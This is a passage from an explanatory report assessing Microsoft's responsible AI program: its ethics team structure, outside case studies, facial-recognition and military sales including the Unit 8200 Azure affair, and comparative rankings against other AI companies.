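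The part-time staff's expertise also matters. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI at companies. They found that responsible AI work had become more professional, but more than 120 of the studies reported that even people assigned to it often lacked expertise and training. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so it is unlikely to be biased against the company. The review covers the industry in general and does not show that Microsoft's own staff were unprepared, but it is a reason not to treat 220 part-time workers as equivalent to specialists.

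### Objecting from inside a product team

Crampton's case for spreading the work has some support in research on separate teams. One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had belonged to a team with its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so its members had to find products to work on. Access often depended on whether a product team had the time and interest. A separate team may therefore speak freely but mostly reach people who already agree with it. A specialist on a design team can raise a problem early, before the feature is built.

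A separate team can also give everyone else an excuse not to act. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), some product managers, usually at larger companies, said they had not acted on responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. One trusted that colleagues had already approved the tool he was using. Microsoft's approach is meant to make responsible AI part of everyone's job, but that may not solve the problem, because 350 people can each assume that someone else has dealt with it.

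The main weakness of placing specialists in product teams is that they may work for a manager who needs the product to ship. The Times reported that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an internal email in March 2023 that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. A specialist would need some courage to recommend a delay to a boss who thought that. Members of a separate group at least have colleagues, and usually a manager, whose job is to raise such problems.

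However, Ethics and Society was less independent than this comparison suggests. *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad* (2023) noted that the team belonged to a group that researches and builds AI services. The executive who passed on the pressure to move quickly also announced the team's closure. The employee who challenged him could do so in front of colleagues, but it made no difference. Being separate made it easier for members to object but gave their objections little influence.

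The Office of Responsible AI is further removed from product launches, because Crampton reports to Brad Smith, who does not run a product group. The office is also Microsoft's best answer to Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. In *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023), Bryson said that Microsoft had embedded ethical principles across the company, but that this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the center.

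The Office can support specialists elsewhere only if product teams follow its rules. Five current and former employees told the Times that product teams did not follow them consistently. Three people involved in the Bing chatbot also said that ethics experts working on it could not find out what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems. Crampton replied that key people had access to the training data. If the three people were right, even experts who worked closely with a product team could lack information they needed.

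Crampton's comparison with privacy has limits too. A privacy specialist on a product team can point to the GDPR and its fines, but in early 2023 an AI specialist who objected to a chatbot often had only the company's own rules to cite. Ahlawat and colleagues also discuss earlier research that found companies kept privacy staff at a distance from product decisions and produced a lot of documents but weak protection. The EU's AI Act should strengthen AI specialists' position, at least on the subjects it covers.

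Most outside commentators were critical. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until Google forced her out in 2020, told the Washington Post that she now saw internal ethics efforts as "window dressing" that companies dropped when it was inconvenient or they were cutting costs. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a similar team at Twitter until Elon Musk laid her off, was more open to Microsoft's approach. According to the Post's article, which Prasashan reprinted, she said that bringing ethics work closer to product development could have advantages if companies were serious about it. A Microsoft spokesman told the Post that some former members of the Ethics and Society team were working in the company's other responsible AI groups.

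Former members of the team spoke to Platformer anonymously. One said that closing the team had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk" and left a gap in the design of AI products as a whole. That worry is about problems that no single product team would notice, even if every embedded specialist were free to object.

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) used public documents to compare Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and found conflict over AI governance less visible at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI. Specialists in Microsoft's product teams may be settling disagreements early, or they may be losing them in private. Public documents would look much the same in either case.

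## How outsiders have judged the rest of the program

Outside researchers wrote two early studies of the program with Microsoft's cooperation, so they could draw on more than public documents. They learned a lot about how the program was organized but much less about whether it changed products. Better evidence on that comes from sales that tested the principles. Since 2025, researchers have also scored Microsoft against other AI companies.

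### The case studies of 2020 and 2021

In 2020 Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, published *Decision Points in AI Governance*, which examines three attempts to put AI principles into practice, including Microsoft's Aether Committee. Newman interviewed Microsoft leaders, including chief scientist Eric Horvitz, and published new details of the committee's structure, according to VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*.

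Aether then had seven working groups, with members from across the company. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), employees could raise a concern about AI through a phone line called Ask AETHER, and the committee wrote reports on these concerns for senior management. The questions covered bias, reliability and threats to human rights, according to Biometric Update's *3 case studies making the case that AI can be developed ethically*.

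Newman welcomed the phone line and executives' involvement, and saw Aether as a sign that ethical leadership has to come from the top. But she cautioned that other organizations might not want to copy it. Wright concluded that the committee's true impact was "still to be seen".

Interviews with leaders could not have settled that question. Executives can explain what a committee is for, but a researcher would need to see the questions employees sent, the advice they got and what the product teams did next to measure its effect. The public was still learning basic facts about Aether's structure three years after Microsoft launched it, so outsiders had little chance of learning these details.

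The second study, the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), covers the whole program. The Forum wrote it with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, whose notice of the study is titled *Ethics Center, WEF, Microsoft Partner to Model Responsible Tech*. As a partner, Microsoft could provide good access, but its involvement also makes a favorable result likely.

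The Forum's summary, *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021), starts with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which users manipulated into posting abuse. Microsoft apologized, and the Forum credits the episode with leading to the principles. It praises the program's structure, which then also included a central engineering group called RAISE. It also praises software such as Fairlearn, which helps data scientists assess and improve the fairness of their models.

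The most useful finding is that Microsoft's Cognition team, which works on computer vision and augmented reality, made responsible AI part of performance reviews. Each member agreed with their manager on a responsible AI goal suited to their job, and the manager considered that goal in the twice-yearly review. This gives engineers a personal reason to spend time on the principles. Microsoft was extending the system to other teams, but the summary includes no results from it.

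The World Economic Forum names no failings in the summary. It reports that Microsoft had adopted, or begun to adopt, most of the best practices on a list that the Markkula Center published in 2018, though "begun to adopt" could describe very different amounts of progress. As evidence that the program worked, it says that three products, including Custom Neural Voice, might have turned out less responsible without it. That is plausible, but the summary offers no comparison to support it.

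The summary also praises Judgment Call and Community Jury, both in the Ethics and Society team's toolkit, but does not list that team among the groups at the center of the program.

### Facial recognition and the police

In its best-known refusal, Microsoft turned down a local police department in California that wanted real-time facial recognition on officers' body cameras and dashboard cameras during patrols. After a Sensitive Uses review, the company decided that this was premature because recognizing faces in an uncontrolled setting was technically difficult and there was a lack of public debate and law on the subject. Microsoft dates this red line to 2018, before it created the Office of Responsible AI.

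A hypothetical example shows why patrols are a hard case. Suppose a camera compares each face it sees with photographs of 1,000 wanted people, and wrongly declares a match in one of every 10,000 comparisons. Each innocent passerby then has about a 10 percent chance of being matched with someone on the list. An officer who passes 200 people in a shift would get about 19 false alarms, each of which could lead to a stop or an arrest. If the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, those groups will also bear more of the false alarms, which is a problem under the fairness principle.

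Checking whether one person matches one photograph is much easier. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition to confirm drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three uses for review, and a champion assessed them with the Office of Responsible AI. Newman found that Aether had also helped decide policy on facial recognition in a US federal prison.

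Reviewing each use separately makes sense, because the same software can be fairly safe in one place and dangerous in another. A prison has a fixed population, decent lighting and staff who can correct a mistake. However, prisoners cannot refuse to take part, so some objections under the human rights part of the review would remain even if the error rate were low.

The California case is good evidence that a review could stop a sale, but weaker evidence of how Microsoft behaves when a lot of money is at stake, since one local police department is a small customer for a company its size. The account of the refusal also comes from Microsoft.

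### Military customers

In 2019, Microsoft won a $10 billion contract to restructure the US Department of Defense's cloud computing. According to Wright, the contract raised doubts about Aether's influence. Microsoft replied that its AI principles did not rule out military work, as long as the systems were safe, reliable and accountable. Aether published no objection, although it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year. VentureBeat reported that Aether also helped write the company's internal policy on Defense Department contracts.

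Microsoft's reading of its principles was fair, because most of them describe how a system should work, with little about who should have it. A targeting system, for example, could be reliable, secure and easy for its operators to understand. Someone who thinks Microsoft should not sell to armies needs a different principle, and the company never adopted one.

This position also saved Microsoft some embarrassment. Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019) contrasted Microsoft's willingness to work with the military and evaluate each project with Google's changes of course. Google had joined Project Maven, an AI project for the US military, and then agreed to drop the contract after its employees protested. Such consistency is a political advantage, but only if the company's evaluations are good enough to catch a project that goes wrong.

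The Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, tested those evaluations. By May 2025 employees and the public were raising concerns about reports that Israel was using Azure and Microsoft's AI to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) responded with a review, which did not find that the Israeli military had broken its terms of service.

On July 1, 59 shareholders with more than $80 million in Microsoft stock, a tiny share of the company, proposed that Microsoft report on how well its human rights due diligence works. These checks are meant to find out whether its business contributes to abuses. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* presents the shareholders' case.

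Five weeks later, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was using Azure for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The system recorded millions of mobile phone calls a day, which officers could replay and analyze, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*. The unit had a "customised and segregated area" within Azure. Leaked documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft said Nadella had not been told what kind of data the unit planned to store.

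Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. A photograph accompanying *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (Nagraj, 2026) shows protesters at the company's Redmond campus that August. In September, after the investigation found evidence for parts of The Guardian's report, Smith told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit in Israel's defense ministry.

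In that message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith wrote that Microsoft was not a government or a country, and that like every company it decided what to offer its customers. The emphasis had changed since 2018, when Microsoft looked to elected governments to set limits in its post on facial recognition. In the Israeli case, Microsoft itself enforced a limit on a government agency through a contract.

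The contract mattered more here than the AI principles. Surveillance on this scale fits the human rights trigger for a Sensitive Uses review, but Microsoft designed that review mainly for AI systems its own teams build or deploy, and a customer that rents storage can build the surveillance system itself. The review's limited scope is a weaker defense if Microsoft's staff customized part of Azure for the unit, because someone could have asked what the work was for.

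IPJC (2026), a faith-based advocacy group, made the sharpest criticism in a shareholder proposal. It pointed out that The Guardian, not Microsoft's own due diligence, had discovered the misuse, and that the newspaper had relied on information Microsoft could not access. The second point partly excuses the company. Under the privacy principle, a cloud provider should not search its customers' files, but without doing so it may be unable to answer for how they use its service.

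Still, Microsoft could have noticed some warning signs without opening any files. At the standard quality of a digital phone line, 11,500 terabytes would hold about 400 million hours of audio. That amount, together with an intelligence unit's request for a separate area, would justify some questions, even though an army could have innocent reasons for storing so much data.

On May 7, 2026, EFF, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and three other organizations in asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses. Reports soon followed that Microsoft had fired its general manager for Israel. EFF said the company appeared to be taking some of the steps the groups had urged, but that their demands remained urgent.

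Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on June 4, ten months after The Guardian's article. It said its factual findings had not changed and promised stronger reviews before signing national security contracts, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry*. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the company would also change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments.

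Both measures address real weaknesses, though neither helps much if an intelligence agency lies about its plans. Before signing a contract, Microsoft can ask what a customer wants to do and refuse customers who will not say. This does not require looking at any data. An employee with a foreign clearance may know a customer's plans but be forbidden to tell managers in the United States.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* describes due diligence at several levels, from the whole company to particular products and sensitive regions, with outside experts typically conducting the formal assessments. Despite this process, the company's first review reported no violation. But Microsoft did cut off part of a country's military within two months of the article, which is a bigger step than declining to sell to a police department.

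### How Microsoft scores against other companies

Two studies from 2025 graded Microsoft alongside its competitors. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against eight promises that the Biden administration had obtained from them, including promises on testing, security, labeling AI-generated content and public reporting. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a company a point for each item that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

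Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' policies for preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Microsoft's entry was its Frontier Governance Framework. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six large companies appear near the top of the first study and also in the second:

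| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% |

Microsoft ranked fourth of 16 companies on the White House promises, well above the average of 53 percent. Its safety framework tied with Amazon's for sixth of 12, at the median. Among the six companies in the table, Microsoft ranks fourth on the promises and joint last on the safety framework.

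The gap between 73 and 18 percent mostly reflects the difficulty of the tests. A company could earn a point from Wang and colleagues with one adequate public document. Stelling and colleagues compared recent policies with practices that other industries had developed over decades, and even the best company scored 34 percent. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would get only 54 percent.

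Microsoft scored 22 out of 30 on the White House promises, one point fewer than Google and two more than Amazon and Meta. Two people scored each item and initially disagreed on about a quarter of them, so small differences in rank do not mean much. Microsoft tied for the highest score on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, while 11 companies got no points.

Readers can identify five of the eight points Microsoft missed from the results, because so few companies earned them. Microsoft got no credit for having a program to detect insider threats, sharing non-public information with the government, or testing against all the risks named in the promises. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

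The fifth point Microsoft missed was for empowering trust and safety teams. To earn it, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, did so. Trust and safety teams do not have quite the same job as Ethics and Society had, but the criterion is close to the question that team's closure raised. Nearly two years after the closure, Microsoft's public documents still did not convince these researchers that it met the criterion.

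Microsoft's framework scored unevenly. It received 28 percent for treating risks, the third-highest mark, and 25 percent for governance, the fourth-highest. It tied for the lowest mark, 7 percent, for identifying risks, which covers how a company chooses the dangers it watches for, looks for new ones and works out how they could cause harm. Nearly every company scored zero on finding new kinds of risk, so Microsoft's weakness was partly shared across the industry. The grades predate the 2026 update to the framework.

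SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

Neither study measured conduct directly. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and news reports, and they gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other behavior contradicted it. Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value. A careful company that publishes little can therefore score worse than a careless one with a detailed policy. Even if The Guardian had reported the Unit 8200 affair earlier, it would not have changed Microsoft's score in either study.

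Studies of AI developers can also leave Microsoft out. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies' flagship models, but not Microsoft's. Grading models suits companies whose main product is a model, but much of Microsoft's influence comes from selling cloud services and other companies' AI.

A California law, SB 53, could make published frameworks a better guide to what companies actually do. Large developers must publish their frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate them, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague enough to be hard to break.
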